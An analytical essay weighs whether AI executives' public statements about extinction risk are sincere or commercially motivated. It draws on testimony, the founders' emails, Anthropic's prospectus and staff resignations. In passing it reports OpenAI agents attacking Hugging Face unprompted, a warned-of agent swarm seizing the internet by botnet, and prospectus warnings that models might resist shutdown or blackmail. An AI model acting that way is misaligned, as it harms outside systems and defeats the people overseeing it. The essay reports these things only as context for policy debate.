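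In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

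His plan had three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

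In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

His timeline has shortened a great deal since 2013, which suits a founder raising money, but AI has also progressed far beyond what he was imagining then. His worry seems to have grown, which is the opposite of what motivated reasoning would produce as his stake rose. He gave a 10–25% chance of catastrophe in 2023 and, in September 2025, a 25% chance that things would go very badly. No estimate is on record from before he had a stake, so nobody can say whether his estimate would be even higher if he didn't have one.

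He has also become more pessimistic about politics. In 2013 he thought it was relatively easy to get people to act on safety, and mentioned how seriously NASA took asteroids. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

One of Amodei's beliefs has hardly changed. In 2013 he thought that making AI work and making it safe might go together, and in 2026 he wrote that careful developers could make the risks very small. Anthropic depends on this belief. Amodei says he founded it on the theory that a careful company could make the world safer than it would be without that company. He already held a version of the belief as a biophysicist, before he had a stake, so selection explains at least part of it. A stake could since have strengthened the belief, but his headline risk estimate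 wouldn't show it, because he could give an unbiased estimate of 25% for the whole industry and still greatly overrate how much Anthropic reduces that risk.

Of Amodei's changes in position, the one on slowing AI looks the most convenient. He now says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. Anthropic was behind OpenAI then. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has more to gain from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. But Amodei already wanted developers to cooperate in 2017, before he had a company or a lead to protect, which counts against a purely commercial explanation. His earlier view doesn't explain why he thought 2026 was the right time to slow down.

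### Sam Altman from 2015 to 2026

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he called for governments to regulate it. A sceptic could object that OpenAI presented itself as the answer to this danger, so the posts may have been early promotion for it. That is possible, though this view of the danger was common among people who had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the year before.

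Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 was vaguer. Senator Richard Blumenthal read the 2015 sentence aloud and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and fellow witness, then told the committee that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman said only then that he feared the industry could cause significant harm to the world. He did support a federal agency that would license the most powerful models.

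That November he said in an interview that he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and that it was going to be great. His September 2024 essay didn't mention extinction, and the only downside he specified was disruption to the labour market. When he testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

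The change in Altman's public position between 2023 and 2025 fits commercial incentives better than the other changes described here. A licensing agency was a distant prospect in 2023. By 2025 legislators had written bills, and OpenAI had fought one in California. The closed developer in the payoff example would have switched from warning to reassurance at that point, and Altman moved in that direction.

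Altman may also have sincerely concluded that AI was easier to control than he had feared, since ChatGPT mostly did what its users wanted. But over the same period he also came to expect AGI sooner, and the reason he gave the Senate for opposing advance approval was competition, not new evidence of safety. Opposing that rule also doesn't show that he thought the risk had fallen, because he could have thought the danger unchanged and become more worried about falling behind China.

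Altman returned to a more cautious position in 2026. In June, OpenAI predicted that AI would be designing its successors by March 2028 (The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, 2026). Three months later, Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By then OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, so Altman had new evidence of danger and also a damaged reputation to repair.

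OpenAI's formal position has changed less than its chief executive's tone. Daily Sabah notes that the company has called since 2023 for an international authority with power to limit the growth of AI capabilities. Such a body would need the agreement of many governments, so supporting it restricts OpenAI very little in the meantime.

### Shane Legg's unchanged date

In December 2009, the year before he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, Shane Legg wrote on his blog that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI around 2025. The most likely year in his full probability distribution was 2025, and the average was 2028. In a 2011 interview he gave a 50% chance by 2028. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and in 2023, as a senior figure at Google DeepMind, Legg gave the same odds and the same year.

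Legg already expected AGI within a few decades when he started a company to build it. Neither founding the company nor selling it seems to have changed the date he predicted, so his stake can't have created the prediction. Selection is a much better explanation, meaning that people who already expect AGI are the ones who start companies to build it.

His case also shows how comparisons over time can mislead. His average date stayed the same, but it was 19 years away in 2009, which wouldn't count as a short timeline, and five years away in 2023. Someone who surveyed him in both years and recorded only the number of years remaining would wrongly conclude that he had become far more optimistic after getting rich.

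Legg was much less certain about risk. When he was asked in 2011 how likely human extinction was within a year or so of human-level AI, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He already had a stake in DeepMind, although Google did not buy the company until more than two years later. He nonetheless called AI his number one risk for the century. Legg therefore resembles the worried people who join AI companies more than founders who think AGI is both close and safe.

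### The quarrel over the calls to slow down

When Amodei published his September essay, many critics thought they recognised a commercial strategy, but they disagreed about what the strategy was.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, told a conference in New Delhi in October that companies gain publicity by talking about the end of the world. He said this talk also persuades investors that the technology must be powerful and regulators that they should block cheaper models that anyone can download. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he called the claim that AI could wipe out humanity "ridiculous" but accepted that engineers had important work to do on controlling AI systems.

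Huang shares Ng's suspicion about regulation but contradicts him about investors. He said on a podcast, described in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*, that constant predictions of catastrophe scare people away from investing in AI. Perhaps both are right about different companies, since a developer may attract money by calling its model dangerously powerful, while a chipmaker loses orders if the whole industry looks risky. Neither offered a measurement, but a researcher could start by comparing how the share prices of AI companies and other technology companies moved in the hours after prominent warnings.

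David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get rules that would sideline its competitors, according to Daily Sabah, which says the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued along similar lines. But the limits Amodei proposed fall on the leading developers, including Anthropic, and a small group that releases a modest free model would be well below the frontier. Someone whose main aim was to crush small rivals would be unlikely to propose that plan.

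Other parts of Amodei's policy would help Anthropic commercially by holding back competitors. The Indian Express notes that he also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times*, which described the plan as an attempt to exclude China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he may well believe it, but the rules that would follow from that belief would also protect his company's revenue.

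Marcus, the witness who had pressed Altman in 2023, said in June 2026 that the two companies' talk of a slowdown seemed to him "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash before they sold shares. The computer scientist Wendy Hall has suggested much the same, and the technology critic Paris Marx also sees commercial motives behind the warnings. The timing partly supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to go public in June, and Devor writes in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that investors expected Anthropic to list in the autumn. But Amodei's long essay on the dangers came out more than four months before the filing, and the attack on Hugging Face came between the filing and the September essay. The September warning is therefore consistent with either real concern or a commercial motive.

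Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the companies want to cut their enormous spending on a race nobody can win. That motive would explain a call for a coordinated slowdown better than the hype theory does. Suppose two rivals each spend $50 billion a year to keep level. If both agree to spend $30 billion, neither loses ground and each saves $20 billion. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But someone who sincerely feared the technology would want the same agreement.

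The companies' promises about acting alone are weaker. In February Anthropic divided its safety commitments into those it would keep by itself and those it would keep only if the whole industry did. In June it proposed a system for suspending the development of the most advanced AI, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah says that condition is widely considered almost impossible to meet. Conditional offers like these reveal little about what a company believes, because it will probably never have to honour them. Letting evaluators in reveals more, because their findings could embarrass the company.

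A different complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas the tobacco industry responded to bad news about cigarettes by sowing doubt and asking for more research. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, likewise says that the real danger lies in present-day surveillance, job losses and concentrated power. Amodei's September essay doesn't fit this complaint neatly, because it covers cyberattacks and economic disruption as well as loss of control, though it contains little about surveillance.

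Karpf doesn't think the head of the leading company should decide how fast the industry goes, and his objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous.

### Do outsiders worry as much?

Alexander answered the critics in October 2026. He argues that experts with no ties to AI companies are just as concerned as those with such ties, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

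For the comparison with outsiders, he first cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He then lists prominent individuals. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Bengio now campaigns about the danger. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

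The survey is much better evidence than the list, because anyone can list famous people on either side. Hinton is also an odd example of an unaffiliated expert, since he worked for Google until 2023. As noted earlier, industry and university researchers both have median estimates of at least 5%. Together with the survey, this makes it very hard to argue that AI companies invented the fear of extinction.

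A company can publicise a belief because it is commercially useful, even if independent experts share that belief. A manufacturer of smoke alarms, for example, can be right about the danger of fires and still have a commercial reason to talk about it. Alexander's comparison is a good defence against the charge that Amodei is making things up, but a poor one against the charge that he times his statements strategically.

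The same survey is also some evidence that a low risk estimate need not come from a commercial stake. A little over half of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, so a large minority put it lower, and most of that minority have no AI company to sell. Many disinterested researchers therefore give low estimates, as does a venture capitalist who says 3%, though Huang's flat dismissal is more extreme than a low estimate.

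### Did the warnings come first?

Alexander is right that several leaders were worried long before the share sales of 2026, so those sales can't have created the concern. Altman wrote his blog post before OpenAI was founded, and Musk called AI our biggest existential threat in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI.

He goes too far in saying that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings". In the 2013 conversation he cites, Amodei was mostly explaining to Yudkowsky why the danger might be smaller than Yudkowsky thought. In November 2026, Amodei himself dated his work on the risks to 2016. Amodei entered the industry with a serious interest in the problem and some hope of solving it, and his alarm seems to have come later.

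Early warnings also don't show that someone's current risk estimate is unbiased. Suppose a founder put the risk at 40% in 2015, the evidence since then should have lowered her estimate to 30%, and her stake lowered it a further 15 points, to 15%. She can truthfully point to more than a decade of warnings, but her estimate is half what it should be. If she stood to gain from alarm instead, her estimate could be biased upward, and her early statements would be the same.

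The records of Amodei, Altman and Musk are good evidence that they sincerely think the risk is worth worrying about, but they don't help decide whether the right figure for that risk is 5%, 25% or 60%.

### Would the plot be foolish?

The companies' treatment of their own staff is the best support for Alexander's claim that the plot would be foolish. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that when researchers from the nonprofit Palisade interviewed AI workers about extinction, most of those who spoke were former employees. Current employees face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that a company that wanted to spread fear wouldn't stop its own people from spreading it.

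This is a strong point against the hype theory in its crude form, which says any frightening story is good for business, but a weaker one against the view that only some are. A company might like its chief executive to warn of danger in an essay that ends with a plan, but dislike an engineer telling an interviewer that her employer is reckless. Employees also haven't been completely silent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly in September that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade.

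Warning about AI risk has certainly had some drawbacks for developers. Mowshowitz cites a poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development and another in which 64% of voters thought AI could plausibly threaten humanity's survival. President Trump called fears of destruction by AI a "hoax", and his administration could cause problems for Anthropic. A company that wanted loyal customers and a friendly government would hardly choose to issue warnings that frighten customers and annoy officials.

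But these polls partly support Marcus. Once most voters want AI to slow down, an executive who agrees is taking the popular side, and he risks little if he expects the president to refuse. Warnings can benefit a closed developer, as in the payoff example, so calling the strategy "dumb" is too hasty. Executives can also pursue a foolish strategy because they think it is clever.

### Which companies' leaders warn

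In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compiled what technology executives had said about the risk of human extinction from AI. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which specialise in advanced AI, had all said publicly that it was possible. The heads of the largest technology firms mostly dismissed the idea or avoided it. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it was overhyped. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Elon Musk was the only current head of one of these firms to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Lovely asked why more Big Tech leaders weren't saying that AI could cause extinction, if saying so served their companies' interests.

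His evidence refutes the theory that Big Tech as a whole promotes fear of extinction. Anthropic could still have a reason to promote it, because the companies make money in different ways. Huang offers reassurance, as the payoff example predicts for a chip seller. So does Zuckerberg, whose company was releasing models for anyone to download and would have lost more than most from a licensing system. Amazon sells computing to many AI companies and would be worse off if regulators kept new ones out.

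La Gazette France reports that Nvidia opposes strict regulation but recommends that customers buy its new system for confining AI agents that misbehave. The company can therefore profit from this smaller danger. If commercial incentives explain what Huang says about risk, we would expect him to acknowledge the risks that Nvidia's products can fix, but no others.

This agreement between theory and evidence gives the theory only limited support, since anyone applying it now already knows what each executive said. Selection would produce nearly the same pattern, because people who thought AI might transform or destroy the world founded companies to build it, while Cook and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, rose through firms that sold phones and cloud computing. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told an interviewer in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".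 He was dismissing the timeline along with the danger, so he isn't an example of someone who expects AGI soon but reports little risk, and his answer would have disappointed an investor looking for promises of imminent AGI.

Two details in Lovely's compilation help distinguish between the explanations. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk while Nadella was dismissing the subject. They worked for the same company, so its commercial position can't explain the difference, and their personal beliefs probably do. Lovely also cites an account of a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg, worried that legislators would think companies like Facebook would do harm, tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. If the account is accurate, at least one executive wanted less talk of risk for the reason the critics give, though Zuckerberg may also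 have believed that the fears were hysterical.

The companies' lobbying is also hard to reconcile with the theory of regulatory capture. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. If OpenAI and Google had been warning of catastrophe to get rules that only large companies could afford, they would be expected to support a bill like this. Both opposed it, as did Meta. They may have wanted different rules, or have favored regulation in principle but not in practice, but they evidently had not been issuing warnings to bring about this law.

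Lovely also reports that Larry Page, who co-founded Google, privately accepts that AI could replace humanity and regards this as the next step in evolution. If so, Page is calm because he wouldn't much mind human extinction, not because he thinks it's unlikely. He could still give a reporter the same relaxed answer as Huang, who thinks extinction won't happen.

A company that changed its business model would provide a cleaner test than any comparison between companies. The payoff theory predicts that if a developer that had always released its models freely began to keep them closed, its chief executive would start to warn about risk within a year or two. He would instead keep reassuring people if his reassurances came from beliefs he had held all along.

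## Private documents and legally binding disclosures

Altman's speeches show that his public position changed between 2015 and 2026, but not whether his private opinion also changed. Of the four explanations, only strategic misreporting predicts that an executive's public statements will differ from what he writes privately, or from what he signs when he could be taken to court for a false statement.

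Private statements aren't always candid. A founder writing to the person funding his company has as much reason to exaggerate as one speaking in public. A diary or a message to a colleague who had nothing to give him would be better evidence.

### How OpenAI's documents became public

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, over its change from a charity to a business. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' messages and gives the source of each. Many come from the court file. OpenAI selected the rest and published them on its blog in March and December 2024 to defend itself. More evidence came out at the trial in April and May 2026, and the journalist Hayden Field lists it in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's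 private journal and quoted from it. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses Musk of choosing snippets that read very differently in context.

Both sides chose documents to win a case about a broken promise, not to show what the founders believed about AGI. But Musk's claims included fraud, so his lawyers would have welcomed an email in which Brockman admitted that AGI was far off while he was telling donors it was near. The archive contains no such email. This is only weak evidence that nobody privately thought AGI was far off, because people can avoid writing such things down. One commenter on the archive, who had read leaked emails from other powerful people, concluded that such people discuss power by phone to avoid leaving a written record.

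### Private dates for AGI

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Brockman about when AGI might arrive. He thought that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment could use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. He was therefore telling colleagues in private that AGI could arrive between 2023 and 2025, and the short timeline wasn't just for the public. But the email was also a pitch to Musk, OpenAI's main funder. It asked for about eight times as many processors and said that the plan would need large amounts of capital.

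In a January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really happen within ten years. He said some of those people wanted to donate and there was a "very large appetite" for investing. This is good evidence that short timelines attract capital, which is one premise of the argument that commercial incentives shape developers' views. It isn't evidence that Brockman doubted the timeline, and in the same email he proposed building massive data centres and growing from about 40 people to 900 in four years.

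Some investors may not have needed convincing about AGI, since a company can pay for a technology just to use it early. Two months later Shivon Zilis, who was keeping Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that four or five large corporations seemed willing to invest just to get access.

Zilis also passed on Altman's remark to her in April 2018 that OpenAI's software for playing the video game Dota had improved so sharply that people inside the company worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought. We would expect inside information to work this way, with an unreleased result changing private estimates. But the account is third-hand, and Altman had reason to impress Musk, whose support he still wanted.

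Even a private forecast can be meant to motivate people. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and that he wanted OpenAI to feel a high sense of urgency. Sutskever replied that the field still lacked key ideas.

### Private views of the danger

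Private messages make it hard to argue that OpenAI's founders invented their fear of AI for publicity. Altman's messages from 2015 match his public warnings that year. He told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He also said that safety should be "a first-class requirement". That November, according to Field, Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" in his January 2018 email, which argued for putting more effort into safety.

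The founders did think carefully about how to present that fear. In June 2015 Altman planned to hold back a letter calling for regulation until the new lab was under way, then release it and present it as the result of his recent thinking about safety. Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed safety work among the ways to keep it.

The reasons OpenAI's founders gave for sharing research differed slightly in private and in public. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote privately that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that OpenAI might one day hold back a dangerous technology, but he explained its current openness only as the way to benefit the world, leaving out the commercial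 motive of recruitment. This omission is milder than lying about the danger, and it fits the view that a company can use a sincere belief for commercial ends.

Brockman's 2018 email also contains optimism that could lead to a low risk estimate. He wrote that only OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. He had a funder to persuade, but nothing in the archive suggests he privately thought otherwise.

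The archive ends in October 2022, so it can't show what Altman was saying in private when his public statements became more reassuring.

### What the founders wrote about money

Brockman and Sutskever sent the most revealing message about motivated reasoning to Musk and Altman in September 2017, while the four were negotiating over a for-profit company. They had realised that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI. They wrote that they hadn't objected earlier because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Their equity had seemed good enough, "so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

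Admitting this put the talks at risk, and Musk broke them off nine minutes later. The admission shows that money led two people with a stake to pay less attention to a serious risk, and that they realised this only afterwards. They also admitted keeping other concerns to themselves for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners. But the risk they had neglected was that one man would control AGI, and they didn't say that money had changed their estimate of the chance of extinction.

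Brockman's journal should be more candid than any email, because he wasn't writing to persuade anyone. In a 2017 entry, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* quotes another entry, in which Brockman predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit company. Brockman said that in the entries he was trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life.

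By his own account, then, Brockman was prepared to mislead a partner about the company's plans. That makes it somewhat more plausible that he would mislead people about AGI, but the entries quoted in these reports are about money and control, and none gives a date for AGI or a probability of catastrophe.

Page Hedley proposed cooperation in a PowerPoint presentation, and Brockman reportedly responded by asking how to raise money and win. This story depends more on memory, because Brockman's reply comes from Hedley's recollection about nine years later, which Alexander quotes from a *New Yorker* article of April 2026. Amodei, who had hired Hedley, was often at odds with Brockman. The recollection is believable, given what Brockman was writing in his journal that year. But it is better evidence of his priorities than of his beliefs, because someone who thinks a race is dangerous may still want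 to win it.

The founders also announced much more funding than the nonprofit received. In November 2015 Musk urged them to claim a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He said the commitment was real and that he would cover any shortfall. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together roughly a seventh of the announced figure. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk testified he gave $38 million. He chose the public figure partly for its effect, but he may have meant to honour it until he fell out with the others.

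Brockman testified that when Musk left OpenAI, he planned to work on AGI inside Tesla and to keep it secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it", according to *Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026). If so, Musk thought that talk of AGI would put investors off, contrary to the usual charge that it attracts them. But Brockman was a defendant describing a private conversation with the man who was suing him, so his word alone doesn't establish much.

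KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims as filed too late. The trial therefore didn't settle who had been honest.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It can first submit drafts confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had done so on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. OpenAI's was still confidential in November, and Altman had said the company wouldn't go public before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

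In September, The State of AI, a small news site, argued that extinction had been an unusually cheap subject for Anthropic until its officers had to sign a document about the risks. The filing can be compared with what Amodei and his colleague Evan Hubinger said in public that autumn:

| Subject | In public, September to November 2026 | In the S-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger: a greater than 10% chance within a decade | Researchers and policymakers have warned of "catastrophic or existential risks" if AI is developed irresponsibly |
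| AI agents out of control | Amodei: a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI systems could cause harm "independently and at scale" |
| AI that builds its successors | Amodei: the law should set speed limits | Progress could outrun Anthropic's safeguards, but without it the company would lose to rivals |
| Slowing down | Amodei: the industry must slow | Anthropic will let in outside evaluators, but will slow down only if others do |

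Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that it makes judgement calls about which models are safe to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. But Hubinger had expressed much stronger doubts about the company's safeguards in September, when he said that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

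The language about extinction is also more distant. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, relaying a Politico report, says that Anthropic attributes the extinction warning to researchers and policymakers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. None of the passages quoted in these reports gives a probability of extinction or a date for AGI.

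Anthropic described the risks more calmly in its prospectus than its staff did in public, which counts against the theory that it talks about extinction to impress investors. If frightening stories sold shares, the prospectus would be the obvious place for them. Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on safety could provoke investigations, unfavourable treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff. The contrast fits better with a company that expects its warnings to worry investors and softens them for that audience. That would be mild strategic misreporting, with the prospectus less candid than the public statements. The calmer tone could also come from lawyers, who prefer conditional statements to bold ones.

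The difference over self-improvement is larger. Amodei wants legal limits on AI systems building their successors, while Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making that process the core of Anthropic's business plan. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic believes it is in a race that it can't leave on its own. But an investor who read only the filing might not realise that the chief executive wanted a law to slow the company's main plan.

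### Why lists of risks say little about belief

A company is much more likely to face liability for leaving a risk out of a filing than for including an unlikely one. Investors who lose money can sue over a material omission, and the officers who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares may be liable too. Warnings also protect a company that makes optimistic forecasts, because American courts are reluctant to let investors sue over a forecast that came with specific cautions.

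Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The length of these disclosures is therefore a poor guide to how worried anyone is. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 38 in that of SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10–20%, so the shorter list is weak evidence that he sees little danger.

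Suppose lawyers would list extinction as a risk 98% of the time if the executives privately thought it likely, and 95% of the time if they thought it very unlikely. Leaving extinction out would then be much more informative than including it. A reader who starts at even odds and finds extinction listed should become only about 51% confident that the executives think it likely. If it is missing, the reader should be about 71% confident that they think it very unlikely.

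Extinction also differs from other risks a company might disclose, because nobody would be left to sue. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a strong reason to be accurate about disasters that investors would survive, such as a huge cyberattack. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large to insure. This warning is probably a better guide to what its executives take seriously than the sentence about humanity, because insurers' answers can be checked.

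A numerical risk estimate in a prospectus would be more useful, but it would guard only against deliberate lying. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if leaving out certain facts made the opinion misleading. A chief executive who signed a prospectus putting the risk at 2% while privately believing it was 10% would therefore risk liability, but one who had convinced himself of the 2% figure would generally be safe if he disclosed what he knew.

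Drafts of a company's IPO filing may reveal more than the final text. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the SEC requires a company to publish every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic submitted its first draft before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before Amodei's September essay. A researcher could compare the versions to see whether the warnings grew stronger after those events or weaker as the sale approached. A researcher could do the same for OpenAI if it goes ahead with a listing, and could also check whether any draft included its March 2028 date for AI designing its successors.

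Filings also disclose contracts, which are harder to dismiss as boilerplate. Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under deals it can't cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. That is $45–64 billion a year, more than the company's revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Its executives must sincerely expect the business to grow. But they needn't expect AGI, because third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, which is already more than the yearly commitment.

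## What people do with their money and careers

Anthropic's cloud contracts are better evidence of what it expects than a speech about growth, because it has to pay for them whether or not anyone believes its forecasts. An outsider can judge people's career and savings choices in the same way, by asking what they gave up and whether they would have made the same choice anyway. A researcher who quits over safety a month before she planned to retire gives little evidence of her beliefs. If quitting costs her most of what she owns, she is probably sincere, but it may still be unclear which belief she was acting on.

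### Three people who left

Alexander cites Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon as evidence that fear of AI is not a corporate plot, though the three gave up very different amounts.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He was 75, which he gave as one reason for leaving, and had sold his start-up to Google ten years earlier, so he probably gave up little by leaving. But he kept issuing warnings after he had no employer to promote. He also said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

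Kokotajlo took a much larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's finding that the agreement banned former staff from ever criticising the company or admitting that the ban existed. TIME puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo wrote that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

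Altman then said he hadn't known about the provision, Getahun reports in Business Insider. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (shares an employee has already earned) and wouldn't do so when people refused to sign. If OpenAI kept that promise, Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end. His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose his equity when he refused.

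He refused a gagging clause, at a financial cost, so that he could criticise OpenAI, whose leaders he had gradually stopped trusting to handle AGI. According to Alexander, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. But a colleague who put it at 10% and hated gagging clauses might have refused too, so the refusal is better evidence of his distrust than of how high he thinks the risk is.

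Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Staff there must stay six months before any shares vest, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so one could argue that he profits from frightening claims about AI. But if profit was his aim, he would have done better to stay at Anthropic for two more months and own shares in both companies.

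Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes the researcher as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". If he is right, some public risk estimates are lower than the private ones. But he named nobody and gave no figures, and someone alarmed enough to resign may hear more fear in a conversation than others would.

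Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, so worried people may be choosing between companies as well as deciding whether to work in the industry. According to Fortune (2026), most of the criticism from people who left earlier was aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff could therefore be more worried than OpenAI's even if neither company had changed anyone's mind.

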